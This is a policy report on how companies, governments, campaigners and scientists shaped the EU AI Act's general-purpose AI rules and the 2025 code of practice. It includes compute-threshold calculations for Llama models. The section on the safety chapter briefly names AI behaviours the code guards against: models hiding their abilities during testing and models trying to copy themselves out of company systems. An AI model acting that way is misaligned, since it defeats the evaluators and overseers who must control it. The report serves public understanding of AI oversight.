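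The group also reports that technology companies' annual spending on EU lobbying rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* gives a later figure of €151 million. These totals cover lobbying on every digital law, so they give little indication of how much was spent on the AI Act.

The documents it obtained from the Swedish government show more about how companies used their resources. Meta sent member states 134 pages in the four-column format that the negotiators used, with "Meta's suggestion" in place of the draft compromise. A charity with two lobbyists could not have produced anything like it. Microsoft wanted to remove references to independent experts, and Google, Microsoft and Meta all opposed the duty to disclose copyrighted training material.

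### European companies join in

European businesses were better placed than American companies to tell European governments that the Act would hurt Europe. In June 2023, some 150 of them backed an open letter warning that Parliament's rules would bring "disproportionate compliance costs and disproportionate liability risks" and widen the productivity gap with the United States. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become an adviser to Mistral AI, helped initiate the letter.

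Mistral, a Paris start-up, had raised €105 million four weeks after its founding. French ministers hoped it would produce a European rival to ChatGPT. Germany had similar hopes for Aleph Alpha, which was raising about $500 million. Cédric O wrote that Parliament's provisions would in effect ban European language models.

The worry was reasonable in principle, because a fixed cost, such as a team of compliance lawyers, is a much heavier burden for Mistral, which then had 18 people, than for Google. Campaigners had two answers. In July, Brakel and Uuk (2023) argued in *FLI Position Paper* that computing power, data and talent would determine Europe's place in AI, whatever the regulation. The other answer was to put the heaviest duties only on the biggest developers.

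In September 2023, The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* proposed three tiers of rules for general-purpose AI. About ten providers of cutting-edge models would have the full set of duties, while more than 400 providers of generative AI systems would have the fewest. It proposed using the computing power used to train a model as a rough measure of how general, and therefore how risky, the model was. Companies know this figure in advance because it accounts for much of their costs. Regulators could replace the measure when they found a better one.

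Spain, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2023, was soon working on tiered rules too. A presidency note of 17 October, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), outlined an AI Office that could suspend a model as a last resort. The office would vet outside experts who would attack models to find weaknesses, and levies on the largest developers could help pay for it.

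Google (2023) objected in a paper circulated that month. If there had to be a top tier, Google wanted officials to define it by testing what models could do, not by "compute, user number or training data", and to leave the details to voluntary codes. Microsoft instead asked for rules on only the most capable models. Its paper was dated 13 October, four days before the press reported the tiers, and Corporate Europe Observatory takes the timing as a sign that Microsoft had inside knowledge.

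### The three-government paper

The plan nearly collapsed in November. On the 9th, several governments in a Council working group opposed any regulation of foundation models. Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk* describes a sudden reversal by Germany, France and Italy under pressure from their national AI companies. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended a meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss.

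The three governments set out their alternative, "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", in a joint paper about ten days later. As Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* explains, developers would publish technical data sheets on their models, covering intended uses and the results of bias studies, and a European body would draw up guidelines. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) adds that there would be no sanctions at first.

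According to TechInformed, the paper mainly argued that the danger comes from how people use AI, not from the technology itself. British ministers had said much the same in their 2023 white paper, and Microsoft had said it to the Commission that March. In both Brussels and London, the argument was weak on AI abilities that are dangerous regardless of how they are used. It also did not help a hospital that could not find out how someone else's model was trained.

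The other motive was economic competition. Robert Habeck, the German economy minister, said at a meeting with his French and Italian counterparts that Europe's future competitiveness depended on developing AI in Europe.

### Who answered the three governments

By 1 December the opposition was broad. Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre that studies foundation models, listed the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now, Open Future, the Future of Life Institute and groups representing artists as supporters of binding requirements. AI researchers wrote letters in support, as did campaigners who had little else in common. Corporate Europe Observatory, for example, thought that talk of existential risk had helped the big companies, yet its *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) defended the same rules as the Future of Life Institute.

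Business was divided. DigitalEurope, whose members include large model developers, argued against tiers. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology firms, wanted requirements on foundation models. Its members mostly build products on other companies' models, so duties on the makers would spare them work they could hardly do themselves. ALLAI had made the same argument about such firms in 2022. The Alliance's position also damaged the three governments' case, because it showed that protecting Mistral and Aleph Alpha was not the same as protecting European business.

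Stanford CRFM estimated the cost of each disclosure duty on its own list. It judged most of the costs minimal, because developers already record how much computing power they use and how well their models perform. Describing training data would cost more and might expose a company to lawsuits. The estimate leaves out legal staff, probably the cost that worried small companies most.

### The December deal

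The negotiators met again on 27 November and made no progress, according to Agence Europe's *European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock on foundation models*. The next day, Spain sent the other governments a compromise in a second note from the Council of the EU (2023). The compromise kept two tiers but reserved the higher one for very large or very widely used models. By 6 December, when the final talks began, a new draft had changed several main points. The table compares Spain's text with *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023).

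| Point | 28 November | 6 December |
|---|---|---|
| When a model is presumed to belong in the higher tier | More than 10²⁶ training operations, or 10,000 business users in the EU | More than 10²⁵ training operations |
| Evaluating the model | All providers | Higher tier only |
| Deliberately attacking the model to find weaknesses | Not listed | Higher tier |
| If a higher-tier provider rejects the code of practice | May rely on self-regulation instead | Needs the Commission's approval for another method |

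The lower threshold covered models trained with a tenth as much computing power, and the last change removed an easy way to avoid the rules. But smaller developers no longer had to evaluate their models. Parliament got enforceable duties on the biggest companies through a stricter higher tier, while a lighter lower tier reduced the burden on companies like Mistral.

The 6 December draft also described systemic risk more fully. Its examples included chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It also listed discrimination, disinformation and threats to privacy, so the examples included concerns of both camps of campaigners.

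The negotiators reached a deal late on 8 December. The Council of the EU's *Council and Parliament strike a deal on the first rules for AI* (2023) describes the talks as a three-day marathon. Member states' ambassadors, including those of France, Germany and Italy, approved the text unanimously in February 2024.

### Mistral's agreement with Microsoft

On 26 February 2024, just over two weeks before Parliament's final vote, Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral in which it would offer Mistral's models to its cloud customers and invest €15 million in the company. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP who had worked on the Act, complained that the plea for European champions had been a front for American lobbying.

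The deal made Mistral look less like a European alternative to the American companies, but the company already had American connections. Corporate Europe Observatory had pointed out in November that Mistral's founders came from Google and Meta, and that the former Google chief Eric Schmidt was a major investor. The new investment was small compared with what Mistral had already raised, and a start-up needs customers and computing power wherever it can find them. The timing doesn't prove that Mistral was speaking for Microsoft in November. The two companies also wanted different things that autumn, when Microsoft was asking for rules on the most capable models and exemptions for the rest.

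A better criticism is that the three governments relied on the weak assumption that a European model developer would keep AI under European control. Mistral and its investors were free to sell to anyone.

### What the Act requires

Every provider of a general-purpose model has to:

- keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request;
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do;
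- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Providers of free, open-source models escape the first two duties unless their model has systemic risk.

Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. Providers have to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its equipment from hackers and thieves. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater.

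The Act presumes that a model has the "high-impact capabilities" behind systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations such as additions and multiplications). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and can try to show that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and Spain's figure of 10,000 business users remains one of the factors it considers.

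### Example: Llama 3.1 405B

Engineers estimate the number of operations with a rule of thumb:

6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or parts of words the model is trained on. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, then about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

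Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

This is nearly four times the threshold, so the Act presumes that the model has systemic risk. Anyone can download it, but the open-source exemption doesn't apply to models in this tier.

The smaller Llama 3.1 70B has 70 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens:

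6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴

That is below the threshold, so Meta has only the lighter duties for this model unless the Commission designates it. Under Spain's November figure of 10²⁶, the larger model would also have been below the threshold.

The main attraction of a compute threshold is that the calculation is simple enough to do before training starts. But the amount of compute doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. A company with better methods or data can train an equally capable model with fewer operations, so a fixed number becomes less reliable over time, which is why the Commission can change it. Stanford CRFM had wanted a threshold based on a model's demonstrated impact on society, such as its number of users. That would have been closer to what lawmakers cared about, but a dangerous model would have been exempt from the stricter duties until it was popular.

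### Who got what they wanted

| Demand | Who made it | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules for all general-purpose systems | Ten civil society groups | Lighter duties, mostly on documentation |
| Outside assessment before sale | Future of Life Institute | Not required |
| A top tier based on training compute | The Future Society | Yes |
| A top tier based on performance, with details in voluntary codes | Google | Compute threshold, with details in a code |
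| No duty to disclose training content | Google, Microsoft, Meta | Public summary required |
| Self-regulation, with no sanctions at first | France, Germany, Italy | Legal duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Access for independent auditors | Stanford CRFM | Not required |

The campaigners won the argument that model makers should have their own legal duties, but lost most of the arguments about independent checks. Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024) criticises the lack of a right for outside researchers to access the models, comparable to the access right in the EU's law on large online platforms.

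The companies failed to keep their models out of the law, but they got room to influence how it would work. The three governments' codes of conduct became a code of practice backed by legal duties, and their period without sanctions became a year in which the duties applied but the Commission could not issue fines. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* says the December talks "severely watered down" most of the binding obligations. That is fair when the Act is compared with the civil society letter of 2022, but the Act is much stronger than the Commission's 2021 proposal or the three-government paper.

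### Would it have happened without the campaigners?

Campaigners were sending in legal wording on general-purpose AI before France brought these systems into the draft, six months before ChatGPT's release. They probably helped most in this early period, when few politicians had thought about the problem and a ready-made article was useful. ChatGPT then made general-purpose AI hard to ignore, which may also explain the detailed rules Parliament wrote afterwards. By 2023 many other people were making the campaigners' case.

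Parliament also had its own reasons to resist the three governments. Its members had voted for binding duties by a large majority, and elections were due in June 2024, so they needed a deal soon but couldn't easily face voters without rules for the best-known kind of AI. The three governments needed a fourth to block the law. They also wanted other things from the talks, such as police use of facial recognition, and may have accepted rules for general-purpose AI in return.

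Events outside Brussels helped too. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November, and Silicon UK reported that this gave the stalled negotiations new urgency. The sudden dismissal also made self-regulation look less reliable. President Biden had signed an executive order on 30 October that required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Spain's first threshold was the same, so the idea of counting operations may have come as much from the US order as from The Future Society.

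The small firms' commercial interests may have mattered more than any of this. Without the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, the dispute in December would have looked like one between European industry and its critics. The campaigners had argued since 2022 that duties on the makers of general-purpose AI would help small European companies, and it helped them greatly that some of those companies agreed.

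## Who shaped the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI?

Thirteen independent experts wrote the code of practice between September 2024 and July 2025, with comments from about 1,000 participants. AI companies had closer access to the drafters than campaigners did, and they won most of the arguments about public disclosure. Safety campaigners did better on outside testing, which stayed in the text for the most powerful models. Rights groups lost the most, because discrimination is not on the final list of risks that every signatory must assess.

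### Why the Act needed a code

Under the AI Act, providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate those models and reduce the risks, but the law gives little detail on how. A formal European standard could supply that detail, but standards take years to write and the duties were due to start in August 2025. Lawmakers therefore included a stopgap in Article 56, which makes the AI Office responsible for encouraging codes of practice. *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Lacourt, 2024) lists the code's subjects as transparency, copyright, and how to classify, assess and reduce systemic risks.

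A company that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance some other way. However, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". The AI Office can still find that a signatory has broken the law. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) overstates the legal benefit by describing it as a "presumption of conformity", which is what a formally recognised standard brings.

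Fines became possible in August 2026, but only for new models. The AI Office has to wait until August 2027 to enforce the rules on models that were already on the market, according to the Commission's announcement, reposted by Portugal Global.

### Who held the pen

The AI Office chose the 13 chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and independence, including having no financial interest in the outcome. They led four working groups on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and company governance. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI who has warned that it could cause human extinction, chaired the group on technical safeguards. Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch MEP, chaired the one on governance. The vice-chairs included Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford CRFM, which had argued for binding rules in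 2023. None of the chairs came from EDRi, BEUC or a similar rights or consumer group.

Everyone else could comment on the code. The AI Office received 427 submissions before drafting began, and the chairs then received 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second, according to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Digital Policy Alert dates the three drafts to 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. Participants had until 15 January 2025 to comment on the second draft, so a charity with one AI specialist had to study dozens of pages over Christmas. Participants had 19 days to comment on the third draft.

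The companies that make the models also had separate workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German group that monitors lobbying, investigated this access using interviews and lobbying papers. On 30 April, Euronews (2025) reported their conclusion that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and weakened the rules on advanced AI. CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* names Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI among the companies with privileged access.

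In June the two groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that they alleged conflicts of interest at consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting. At the end of that month Paul Nemitz, a long-serving Commission official, and Amin Oueslati of The Future Society objected in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the Commission was again giving a few leading American companies privileged access, just as the text was being finished.

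The chairs listed the separate workshops in the drafts, so their existence is not in dispute. There was a good reason to hold them, since the companies know how they test their models and a voluntary code is of little use if nobody signs it. But a company could use a workshop to argue against outside testing with no campaigner there to reply. The chairs answered such criticism in general terms, saying they wanted the process to be "as transparent and accessible to stakeholders as possible". The Commission describes the code as the work of independent experts in a "multi-stakeholder process".

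The chairs added notes to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explaining why they had changed each part, and often whose comments had led to the change. These notes make the chairs' decisions easier to judge and are better evidence of influence than a count of meetings.

### Which risks must every company assess?

The first draft listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, alongside cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control, automated AI research and manipulation, according to DLA Piper (2024). In the second draft, the chairs narrowed the discrimination risk to "large-scale, illegal discrimination" and left out deliberate misuse, but companies still had to treat it as a systemic risk. Another list, of risks that companies promised to consider, included privacy and child sexual abuse images.

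The third draft also moved discrimination to the second list, and companies could decide whether to consider the risks on that list further. Rights groups protested that the chairs had made it optional to consider harms to fundamental rights. In late March, MEPs who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. ANSA (2025) quotes them as accusing the drafters of "completely reinterpreting and narrowing a legal text" that Parliament and the Council had agreed, which they called a "dangerous, undemocratic move". Eunews (2025) reported that the concern came from the four groups that make up Parliament's majority, so Virkkunen could not dismiss it as a complaint from the left.

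Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, left the talks on 2 April. It blamed "the absence of safeguards for the right to information" and the technology industry's "overwhelming influence", according to Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European ‘AI Code of Practice’ negotiations*. It was particularly worried about deepfakes and mass disinformation. Leaving drew attention to the problem, but the group then had no part in the last three months of drafting.

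Both sides of this dispute could quote the Act. Its definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, which supports the MEPs. But it covers only risks specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. A cheap, outdated model can reject women's job applications as unfairly as the newest one, whereas only a very capable model is likely to help someone make a biological weapon. The chairs had also explained in the second draft that they preferred to focus on risks that a model's maker could assess. Discrimination in hiring depends heavily on how an employer uses the model, which the maker may never see.

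That is a reasonable argument for treating the two kinds of risk differently, but it doesn't fully support the companies' position. As the Future of Life Institute argued in 2022, a bias in one widely used model can spread to every product built on it.

The final text is a compromise. All signatories must assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model;
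- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

Companies must also follow a process to identify other systemic risks, in which they "will draw upon" examples such as discrimination, threats to privacy and free expression, and sexual images made without consent. So they can't ignore fundamental rights, as they perhaps could have under the third draft. But a company may conclude that discrimination by its model is not a systemic risk, and the code then requires it to do nothing more about it. The company must describe its process to the AI Office, which could disagree.

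*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* concludes that the four compulsory risks are mostly traditional AI safety concerns and cover fundamental rights only to a very limited extent, under manipulation. The rights groups' complaint therefore still largely applied to the final version.

### Must an outsider test the model?

Safety groups complained that the drafters were weakening external testing and other safeguards. According to the chairs' notes, some participants wanted stricter testing requirements than those in the first draft, while others wanted testing to be entirely voluntary. Model providers warned that there were too few qualified testers and that the requirement could turn into a system of approval before release.

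In the second draft, the chairs tried to satisfy both sides. A company would need outside assessors before release only for risks where it could not show that its model was no more dangerous than those already on the EU market, or where it lacked the expertise to do the assessment itself. If it could not find a qualified assessor, it could rely on its own staff and explain why. It could also disagree with the assessors' conclusions.

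The final rule is simpler and somewhat stricter. A company must have independent outsiders test its model for each systemic risk, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one the company knows well. The second is for a company that looked for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. That company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

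The first exception had a gap, because any model released before July 2025 could serve as the safe model for comparison, even if nobody had assessed it under the code. But the new model must score no higher on tests of general ability and of the particular danger, apart from minor gains that do not raise the risk, so almost no new frontier model in late 2026 could qualify. The second exception is more worrying, because the company judges who is "adequately qualified".

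After release, signatories must also give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can't normally delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days. The second draft had suggested 60 days' notice. The final rules on testing don't support the complaint that the drafters had weakened the code, at least compared with December 2024. But the code doesn't give anyone outside the company a veto over the release.

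### What can the public see?

The disclosure rules clearly shifted in companies' favour. Each signatory must write a safety framework, which sets out how it manages risks in general, and a "Model Report" on each model. The second draft committed companies "at a minimum" to publishing both, or similar documents, with some material removed. The suggested deadline for a Model Report was five days after release. The chairs said they had already relaxed this part because providers found it too burdensome and thought it went beyond the Act.

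The third draft dropped all such performance indicators, including the five-day deadline. The final text sets no deadline and requires companies to publish only summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. Companies can remove sensitive commercial information. With its 22-day delay on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google would have missed the second draft's target by more than two weeks. A company that did the same today could argue that it had complied with the code.

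The companies had a fair legal point, since the Act requires providers to give information to the AI Office and customers, but not to publish risk reports. The chairs later wrote that they had faced "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints". Still, campaigners such as PauseAI depend on published documents to hold companies to their promises, and the AI Office can't easily share what it receives in confidence.

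Some other safeguards became weaker between the second draft and the final text, but others became stronger.

| Subject | Second draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Model Report to the AI Office | Due at release; companies encouraged to send it two weeks earlier | Due at release; may be up to 15 business days late if an interim report is sent |
| Company's review of its own framework | Every six months | Every 12 months, or sooner if there are signs of a problem |
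| Whistleblowers | A separate commitment, mostly restating EU law | Protection appears among examples of a "healthy risk culture" |
| First report of a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | Within two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Keeping records of incidents | At least 12 months | At least five years |

In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs responsible for the safety and security chapter asked the AI Office to open a dedicated reporting channel for whistleblowers, because current legal protections were limited.

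### Pressure from companies and Washington

Corporate Europe Observatory found that Meta, in a confidential paper in early 2025, called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a "significant threat to AI innovation in the EU". The US mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to oppose the code. The trade association CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, complained that even the final version placed a disproportionate burden on AI providers.

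Organisations representing journalists, literary translators and authors pushed in the other direction. On 21 March 2025 they sent a joint letter to Virkkunen calling the code's direction "simplified", "toxic" and "industry-friendly", according to the European Federation of Journalists' *Not fit for purpose* (2025).

The code missed its legal deadline of 2 May 2025. Agence Europe's *European Commission postpones publication of ‘General-Purpose AI Code of Practice’* attributes the delay to widespread criticism and an "intense lobbying campaign by the digital giants". The Commission published the final text on 10 July, about three weeks before the Act's duties began.

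The effect of the American government's letter is hard to judge. It came after the third draft, which had already removed discrimination from the compulsory list, and outside testing stayed in the code afterwards. The effects of the companies' detailed comments on earlier drafts are much easier to see.

### Who signed?

Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies had signed by 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. By September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 names, with xAI counted separately. Several very small firms were no longer on it and Black Forest Labs, a German maker of image models, had joined, but none of the big developers had left. Google had signed despite warning that the Act and the code could slow down AI in Europe.

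Meta is the most prominent company that refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, announced the decision in July 2025, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The second complaint has some force against the code's provisions on publication, but is weaker against those on risk assessment, which the Act requires anyway. Meta had been objecting since at least its paper on the second draft, and the concessions of the next few months did not change its mind. It still has to comply with the Act, but must find its own way of proving that it does.

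xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation, and that the copyright provisions went too far. The Commission replied that xAI would have to show by "alternative adequate means" that it met its duties on transparency and copyright. Leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are also missing from the list.

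The Commission was still using the July 2025 text in September 2026. The chairs had recommended a review about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. Signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, on applying the code consistently, which gives them a regular forum for discussing its meaning with their regulator. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reported that in July 2026, with fines about to become possible, OpenAI publicly set out how its safety work followed the code.

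### What the safety chapter requires, step by step

The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The chairs wrote it on the assumption that this would mean between five and 15 companies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the "clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects developers to test and protect such models. A signatory has to:

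1. **Write a safety framework.** For each of the four compulsory risks, the company defines measurable levels of dangerous ability and the precautions each level would need. It also estimates when its models will reach the next level. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy.
2. **Identify the risks of the model.** These are the four compulsory risks and any others that the company's own process turns up. The company then describes how each could lead to harm.
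3. **Analyse each risk.** Testers try to bring out everything the model can do and watch for signs that it is hiding its abilities. At least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. The company then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
4. **Decide whether the risks are acceptable, with a margin for error.** If they are not, the company must add safeguards and assess the model again before going further. It may have to restrict the model or withdraw it from sale.
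5. **Protect the model.** Safeguards must withstand people who try to get round them. Security must at least stop a group of about ten experienced hackers with a budget of up to €1 million and several months to work. It must also guard against insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems.
6. **Send the AI Office a Model Report.** This explains why the company considers the risks acceptable, with the results of its tests and at least five random samples from each.
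7. **Keep watching after release.** The company has two days to report serious and irreversible damage to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It must normally update the report on its most capable models every six months.

The company must also make named managers responsible for these risks and give them enough staff, money and computing power.

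Suppose a new model is much better at breaking into computer networks than the company's last one. The company can't treat it as similarly safe, so it must look for outside evaluators. If the model has reached a level that is unacceptable under the framework without stronger safeguards, the company must add them and test again before release. The AI Office receives the company's reasoning and can question it, but doesn't have to approve the decision.

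Much of this resembles the safety frameworks that companies promised at the Seoul summit, and each company still sets its own thresholds. The main difference is that a regulator that can fine them now reads the results. The Model Report must also describe how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems. Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal right to that information.

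### What advocates can fairly claim

Outside testing is the clearest success for safety campaigners. The chairs recorded that providers resisted strict requirements and that other participants "strongly emphasise" compulsory testing before release. The final rule is closer to what those participants wanted. Campaigners probably also deserve some credit for the protections for independent evaluators, although the chairs noted that few people had objected to these.

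Campaigners have a weaker claim to have influenced the list of compulsory risks. Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control were in the first draft, before anyone had commented on it, and negotiators had already used similar examples in December 2023. Campaigners may have helped to get these risks into the Act, but by 2024 the code had drafters who shared many of their concerns, including Bengio, who already believed that people might lose control of AI.

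Rights groups had less help from inside and had to rely on public protest and the MEPs. They probably won the return of fundamental rights to the compulsory process for identifying risks, which came between March and July 2025, soon after the protest. They did not get discrimination back on the main list. The companies can be credited with the limits on publication, since the chairs recorded that providers had asked for them.

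## Have scientists' open letters changed the EU's rules?

Yoshua Bengio could influence the code of practice by helping to write it. Most researchers who wanted to change the EU's AI rules had to try from outside, often by signing an open letter. The EU adopted a good part of what the signatories asked for, but there is little evidence that the letters were the reason.

### Opposite advice in April 2023

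While the European Parliament was settling its position on the AI Act, two groups of researchers gave EU lawmakers nearly opposite advice within about two weeks. The first group included staff of AI Now, the Mozilla Foundation and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded after leaving Google. It published the policy brief *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”* (Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues, 2023). According to the Mozilla Foundation's *AI Experts Say GPAI Poses Serious Risk*, 57 people and institutions joined them. Those who joined ranged from Abeba Birhane, a critic of talk about superintelligence, to Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety published a statement on extinction risk the following month.

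The brief's signatories wanted the law to regulate general-purpose AI from the start of development, for much the same reasons the Future of Life Institute had given in 2022. They also wanted the law to define such AI well beyond chatbots, to include even adaptable statistical models that predict patients' health or allocate welfare payments. They asked for thorough evaluations, with outsiders consulted on the methods, instead of a few narrow tests that companies could treat as a formality.

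Gebru and colleagues' most specific objection was to an exemption in the Council's draft. A developer could avoid its duties by ruling out all high-risk uses in the instructions, unless it had good reason to expect misuse. They compared this to the privacy notices that websites rely on, which few people find informative.

LAION, a German non-profit that publishes open data and models, organised the other appeal, *An Open Letter to the European Parliament*, released on 28 April. Twenty-seven named individuals supported it, along with the research network ELLIS and a German association of more than 400 AI companies. Most of the individuals were computer scientists, including Sepp Hochreiter, a pioneer of neural networks. The supporters thought strict rules for all foundation models would leave Europe dependent on a few foreign companies, because university teams and volunteers could not comply.

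LAION had three requests for Parliament:

- make it reasonably possible for open-source developers to comply, with exemptions where appropriate;
- match the rules to a model's actual risk, and reconsider the "vague" definition of general-purpose AI;
- set up public supercomputing centres where researchers could study large models.

Open Future's *Concerns Over the Impact of the AI Act on Open-Source R&D* (2023) notes that LAION published its letter to Parliament after news that Parliament had already agreed on its position. In September, LAION followed it with a more ambitious appeal, *Towards a Transparent AI Future* (2023), which asked lawmakers to regulate AI's applications and not the underlying technology. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, signed the September appeal.

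The final Act put duties on model makers, as the policy brief's signatories wanted, but exempted many open-source developers from some of these duties, as LAION wanted. The exemption was a real change, because neither the Commission's proposal nor the Council's 2022 position had treated open-source AI as a separate category. But Mistral, which also released models openly and had the French government's support, wanted it too.

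### Against self-regulation, November 2023

On 26 November, the Brussels ethics institute AI4People sent *Urging the Approval of the EU AI Act* (2023) to Emmanuel Macron, Giorgia Meloni and Olaf Scholz, whose governments wanted companies to regulate their own foundation models. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the institute's president signed it, with 16 others. Most of these were academics, and several specialised in law, ethics or information systems. One worked at Deloitte, and another was a former director of the trade association DigitalEurope.

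The signatories wanted binding rules instead of codes of conduct, and they wanted the AI Act passed before the June 2024 elections could delay it. They argued that self-regulation gives companies that spend little on safety an advantage over those that take it seriously, and that it would leave honest companies unsure whether regulators would later object to their products.

The signatories asked for the Act "in its original form". They presumably meant the text that the three governments were trying to change, because the Commission's original proposal had no rules for foundation models.

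Negotiators agreed on legal duties 12 days after the letter, and all three governments approved the result in February 2024. This appears to be the most successful of the letters, but Parliament, small technology firms and many campaign groups were already resisting the three governments when it went out. Spain's compromise two days after the letter still let some developers choose self-regulation, so the letter had no obvious immediate effect on the draft.

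### A strong code of practice, June 2025

On 25 June 2025 more than 40 academics and organisations wrote to Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission president, about the unfinished code of practice. CADE's *European Commission faces pressure as deadline nears for AI Code of Practice* names Geoffrey Hinton, Daron Acemoglu and Stuart Russell among the signatories. They asked her to resist lobbying that would weaken the code, and objected that the March draft had made it optional to assess risks to fundamental rights. CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code* quotes their warning that big developers had "drastically scaled back transparency and the rigour of safety-testing".

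The Commission published the final code 15 days later. It partly adopted the signatories' position on fundamental rights and kept outside testing, but it cut back what companies must publish. Agence Europe's *MEPs Benifei and McNamara welcome “first level of protection”* (2025) reports that the two MEPs, who lead Parliament's working group on AI, called the code a "compromise".

The Commission has since described the duty on fundamental rights more firmly than the code does. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission listed threats to fundamental rights, along with cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, as risks that the most advanced developers must address.

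It's hard to give the scientists much credit for this, because MEPs had made the same complaint in March. Children's and other civil society groups repeated it in 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), adding child sexual abuse material and intimate images to the list of neglected risks. By late June the chairs had been considering the problem for about three months.

### The quarrel over "AI hype"

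In November 2025, von der Leyen received a very different letter, asking her to withdraw a statement about AI. In a budget speech that May, she had said that "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but that she now expected it "already next year". The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) published the letter, signed by 73 scientists, on 10 November, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). A week later, Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, put the number of signatories at more than 200.

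The letter's text appears in a Czech blog post, *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025). Its signatories had learned from a Commission disclosure that the Commission President's forecast relied on statements by Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Jensen Huang, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and the chip maker Nvidia. They called these "marketing statements". RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* reports that they asked her to retract the claim, check what companies say about their products, and seek impartial scientific evidence.

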